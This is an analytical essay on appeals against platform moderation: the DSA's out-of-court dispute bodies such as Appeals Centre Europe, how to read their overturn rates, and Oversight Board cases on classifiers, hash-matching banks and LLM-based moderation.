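Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a moderation dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body must be independent of the platforms and should normally decide within 90 days. Users pay little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and normally can't recover its own costs if the user loses. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body's decisions don't bind the platform, and the user can still go to court.

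Ireland's media regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe in 2024. The trust behind the Oversight Board gave the Centre a start-up grant, and the Centre charges platforms a fee for each case. The fees give it a reason to want more disputes, though Article 21 forbids tying decision-makers' pay to the outcome.

Suppose the woman in Antwerp brings her dispute over the bus comment to the Centre. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, she has six months from the removal to fill in a short form, which is free and can be completed in Dutch. Staff check that she has given enough information and that the Centre covers the subject. The Centre does not take cases on subjects such as illegal content, copyright or hacked accounts. From April 2025 to March 2026 it received over 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

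The Centre then asks the platform for the comment. If the platform sends it, reviewers judge whether the removal followed the platform's own rules and exceptions, with reference to human rights. The woman should win, because the rules in her case allow people to quote a slur to condemn it. The Centre tells her and the platform its decision after 65 days on average, and the platform decides whether to restore the comment.

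If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. Without this rule, a platform could block a dispute by not replying. But the Centre makes a default decision without having read the comment, so it does not find that the removal was wrong and gives the platform no argument for reversing it.

The Centre made 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions (72%) by default, without reviewers seeing the content. In the rest, reviewers saw the content and overturned the platform 1,714 times and upheld it 1,193 times, an overturn rate of 59%. Counting the default decisions as overturned would raise that rate to 88%, but would include cases that nobody had examined.

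Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they could not find the post behind a suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Camille Hanson, who ran her English-teaching business from Portugal, could probably have brought such a dispute, but it would most likely have ended in a default decision that left her accounts closed.

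### What a 70% overturn rate measures

Hate speech was the policy area that users challenged most. Where reviewers saw the post, the results were:

| Dispute over hate speech | Decisions | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left the post up | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |
| Platform removed the post | 77 | 35 (45%) |

For posts left up, the rate was 83% on TikTok, 74% on Instagram, 61% on Facebook and 58% on YouTube.

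These figures, like reversal rates on internal appeals, do not measure how often platforms are wrong, because people choose which decisions to dispute. A campaign group that submits only the worst posts it finds could get a high overturn rate even against a platform that rarely makes mistakes.

Campaign groups brought a large part of these disputes. Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which reviewers examined a post that a platform had left up. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the reviewed disputes from the Slovak group, digiQ, 67% of those from the Belgian group and 64% of those from the Polish one. These rates may differ because some groups chose posts more carefully than others, or because platforms moderate Slovak worse than Polish. The differences between platforms could also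 partly reflect which group complained about which platform.

Missing content distorts the figures further. Reviewers can open the user's link if a post is still online, but they can't see a removed post unless the platform provides it. Platforms didn't provide the post in about two-thirds of the disputes over removals that the Centre decided. If platforms more readily send posts when they feel sure the removal was right, the 45% understates their mistakes in disputed removals. It could also overstate them, for instance if platforms don't defend minor cases.

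The 77 removals are still useful evidence about individual mistakes. Reviewers with no stake in the platforms' original decisions thought 35 of these posts should have stayed up. Facebook restored only about 12% of hateful-conduct removals after internal complaints in early 2025, so its own reviewers plausibly reject some good appeals. But the Centre's sample is small and covers several platforms.

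The Centre does not separate automated decisions from human ones, so its figures can't show whether classifiers or reviewers cause more of the errors. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed, but the Centre gives no count of either. To find the source of the errors, a researcher would need to know how each platform handled each post, from the first automated score to the reply to the user's report.

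### Compliance and critics

Platforms do not consistently tell the Centre whether they have carried out its decisions. TikTok restored a Romanian user's account after reviewers found that the user's post had not attacked a protected group. In March 2026 Meta restored an artistic nude that a Czech photographer had posted on Facebook. These examples seem to be exceptions. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that platforms have implemented. The platforms either rejected the others or did not answer. Even allowing for the roughly one-third of decisions that sided with the platform, compliance appears to have been very low.

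Some critics think outside review pushes platforms to remove too much. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative American group, accuses the Oversight Board of "pushing censorship" over its decisions from April 2025. By the group's count, the Board overturned Meta's choice to leave a post up in six of the 11 cases.

The Centre's figures partly support this objection. In the hate-speech cases it reviewed, the Centre ruled against platforms for leaving posts up about 29 times as often as for removing them. Its decisions apply the platforms' rules, which often ban speech that the law allows. A platform that has to pay each time it loses may also find it cheaper to remove a reported post than to defend leaving it up.

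A platform can avoid that pressure by rewriting its rule or, as platforms have mostly done, ignoring the decision. The imbalance also comes largely from who brings disputes and which posts reviewers can see. If platforms sent the Centre all the content they removed, it could help more people whose lawful posts were taken down, a remedy free-speech groups should want. The objection would be much stronger if the decisions were binding.

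### A board that chooses its cases

The Oversight Board began work in 2020, with academics, media veterans and civil-society figures among its members, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The trust partly separates the Board's budget from Meta, but Meta still decides whether to add more money.

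Users sent the Board nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022, and it ruled on 12 high-profile cases, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds*. In its annual report for 2023, the Oversight Board (2024) counted more than 50 decisions, about 90% of which overturned Meta. That percentage is even less useful as an error rate than the Centre's 70%, because the Board looks for cases that raise wider problems and issues short summary decisions when Meta has already admitted its mistake.

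Even a much larger Board could not check Meta's decisions one by one. In an opinion on how Meta treats its most powerful users, the Oversight Board notes that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. At 99% accuracy, Meta would still make about a million mistakes a day.

The Board therefore relies heavily on recommendations. A panel of five members prepares each standard decision, and a majority of the full Board approves it. Meta must obey the ruling on the post and respond publicly to the recommendations within 60 days. By the end of 2025, Meta had committed to implement, or to explore implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Meta can explore a recommendation and then refuse it.

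### The wampum belt

In August 2021 an Indigenous artist in North America posted a photograph of a wampum belt, a traditional art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt was about unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", quoted a slogan from the campaign to assimilate Indigenous children by force. The artist explained the belt's subject and title, and wrote that the only purpose was to raise awareness.

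The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision describes how Facebook came to treat the post as hate speech. No user had reported it. One classifier's confidence that the content broke the rules was not very high, but another predicted that many people would see it. Because hate speech does more harm when it spreads widely, the system sent the post to a human reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and another reviewer upheld the removal.

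Meta restored the post on 27 August, after the Board had selected the case, but did not tell the artist until 30 September. The Board found the post to be an unambiguous example of counter-speech.

The software acted fairly cautiously, sending the post to a human reviewer because its confidence was low. A better classifier might have prevented the removal, but two reviewers then read the post and made the same mistake. Both worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about residential schools. Meta said they didn't need that knowledge because the artist had stated the post's purpose. Meta did not tell the reviewer who handled the appeal that anyone had contested the removal, because it thought this would bias the review.

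Meta could not explain the error, partly because its moderators do not record their reasons. The Board also asked for data on the classifier's performance and thresholds, but Meta said it did not have time to prepare them. Meta also did not measure how accurately it handled counter-speech. Its reviewers marked posts only as violating or not, so it had no ready sample of posts that a policy exception protected. Good overall accuracy could therefore hide poor results on counter-speech.

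The Board asked Meta to credit the Board's review when Meta corrected a mistake, to test whether reviewers did better when they knew they were hearing an appeal, and to measure accuracy on counter-speech. In February 2023, Meta introduced notices that mention the Board's role, and it also did part of the accuracy work (Meta, 2023). By 2024 the Board counted the accuracy recommendation as implemented, but in *Political Korean Poem* (Oversight Board, 2024) it overturned another hate-speech removal and linked such errors to a lack of context and local-language knowledge. JTA (2023), a Jewish news agency, reports a similar case in which Meta removed a video condemning antisemitic remarks by the rapper Ye.

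### What people write when they appeal

Meta replied that it had already done research similar to the test of appeals. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* describes that research. In June 2018, Meta gave people a text box in a second round of appeals and told reviewers that someone had already reviewed the content. Only 2% of the information people provided supported overturning the decision. Many wrote that they disagreed with the rules, or just expressed anger. A later experiment combined a text box with a menu of reasons, such as that Facebook had misunderstood the post's context, and the results suggested that context could affect outcomes.

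Meta eventually added a menu to hate-speech appeals, following a recommendation from another Board case in 2021. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate-speech removals, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. About 80% of the people appealing used the menu, and one in five of those chose "to raise awareness", which comes to more than 1.1 million appeals that month. The Board doesn't report how many of them succeeded. Users also can't explain through a menu whom they were quoting, so the text box that Meta must now add in the EU could still help.

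The 2% from the 2018 experiment is a reason to expect modest results from that box, but not to dismiss it. If 2% of seven million appeals contained a good explanation, that would be 140,000 appeals a month, though they would be hard to find among the complaints about the rules. In 2021 the Board recommended that appeals claiming an exception get priority for human review, and Meta still listed the recommendation as under assessment in June 2026.

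### One cartoon, many removals

Meta automates some removals by matching posts against banks of images and videos it has already made decisions about, rather than by prediction. Software converts each banked file into a string of data called a hash, compares other posts with it, and applies the earlier decision to any match. Meta has banks for hate speech, dangerous organisations and other policies. Matching spares reviewers from judging the same image thousands of times, but it also repeats any mistake in the original decision.

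In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, altered to show three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta's software removed the cartoon because a reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank of images associated with criminal organisations. The user appealed. Meta kept the post down but changed the reason to incitement to violence, which was also wrong.

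The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users appealed against removals of the same image and 210 won. Each successful appeal restored a post, but the cartoon stayed in the bank of images that Meta used to find and remove copies. The appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about the case. Meta then restored all the remaining copies. It would not let the Board publish how many there had been, arguing that the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

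The user who reached the Board was presumably one of the five whose appeals failed. If that appeal had succeeded, the Board might never have learned about the bank. The 210 reviewers who restored a post each corrected one removal but not its cause, as a moderator does when she publishes a comment that Perspective scored too high. But a bad entry in a bank is much easier to fix than a biased classifier, because someone can delete the entry.

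The Board recommended that Meta review a bank entry when appeals against it frequently succeed, set time limits for removing mistaken entries, and publish error rates for its banks. Meta partly accepted the first two. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry once a small number of appeals have succeeded and successes are reasonably frequent compared with failures. If the limit were ten successful appeals, for example, the software would have stopped removing the cartoon after about ten or eleven appeals instead of continuing past 215.

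By May 2023 some banks also required at least three reviewers to agree before adding an entry. In June 2026, nearly four years after the decision, Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed the work on reviewing entries as complete but the time limits as still in progress. Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks because a later step might correct an error made in an earlier one. In the cartoon case, the later step corrected 210 errors but left their source in place, the kind of failure that published rates could expose.

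### Correcting a rule or a classifier

The two bodies have dealt with very similar racist abuse. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent the Centre hundreds of disputes about Instagram posts during and after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. When the Centre published its figures, it had reviewed 20 of these posts and overturned Meta's decision on all 20, but several were still online.

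In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to make the same comparison, and called for better training data. In April 2026 Meta agreed to audit the data behind its hateful-conduct enforcement and to keep adding examples of emojis in all languages. If it does this well, its classifiers could catch thousands of posts that nobody has appealed. Meta would also need to include harmless examples, or the classifiers might learn to flag a monkey emoji in a post about a zoo, much as early versions of Perspective flagged "gay".

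Meta has changed a classifier in response to the Board before. After software removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, the company improved how Instagram recognises relevant text in images. In 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers about 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Engineers could identify and address the cause of the error because the words "breast cancer" were in the picture. It would be harder to train a classifier to tell whether a slur is an insult or a quotation.

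Meta can easily change the thresholds at which its classifiers remove content, but the Oversight Board has no direct power over them. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for removing hate speech and other violations in content from Israel and Gaza. Its systems missed fewer violations but also removed many harmless posts. In one case, Meta removed a video from Al-Shifa Hospital and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, with no human review of either decision. The Board overturned the removal, but Meta had to comply only for that video and did not have to change its thresholds.

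The Board has also had limited success in changing Meta's rules. In April 2025 it issued 17 recommendations on the policy changes Meta had made that January, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One was to remove the word "transgenderism" from the hateful-conduct policy. Another was to assess how the changes might harm LGBTQIA+ people and report on this every six months. Meta was still assessing the feasibility of both in June 2026.

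The Centre judges each post under the platform's existing policy, so it cannot recommend a new rule in its decisions, but it can affect policy indirectly. In March 2026 European officials invited it to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and it sent them examples from the three campaign groups. The DSA also lists carrying out such bodies' decisions among the ways large platforms can reduce those risks, so the European Commission could use a record of ignored decisions as evidence.

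### The Board's work on language models

In its 2024 paper on automation, the Board draws general lessons from these cases. It asks companies to continually test how their systems affect the users most at risk, to judge the systems on more than English-language benchmarks, and to share data with outside researchers. It also wants human-rights experts involved while engineers are still designing a system. In the wampum belt case, the Board could only ask about a classifier that was already running, and it did not get the data it wanted.

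On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board announced a project to write guidance for any company that moderates with LLMs. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, and has asked the public for comments on how to test such systems, when to pass a post to a human, and what to tell users. It has not yet published its findings.

Language models might solve one problem from the wampum belt case. Meta did not ask reviewers to record which exception protected a post, because this would have taken time. An LLM could add a reason such as "quotes hate speech to condemn it" to each label at little cost, which would make it easy to collect examples of counter-speech. People would still have to check these examples. They would also have to check a sample of the removals, because counter-speech that the model mistook for hate would not be among the examples. The exception that the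 model states might also have had no influence on its decision.

The confidential access could let the Board ask for such tests before the system has removed millions of posts. But the Board depends on Meta for both this access and its funding, and outsiders will be able to check its conclusions only if Meta lets the Board publish the error rates behind them. In the Colombian case, Meta would not let the Board publish even the number of removals.
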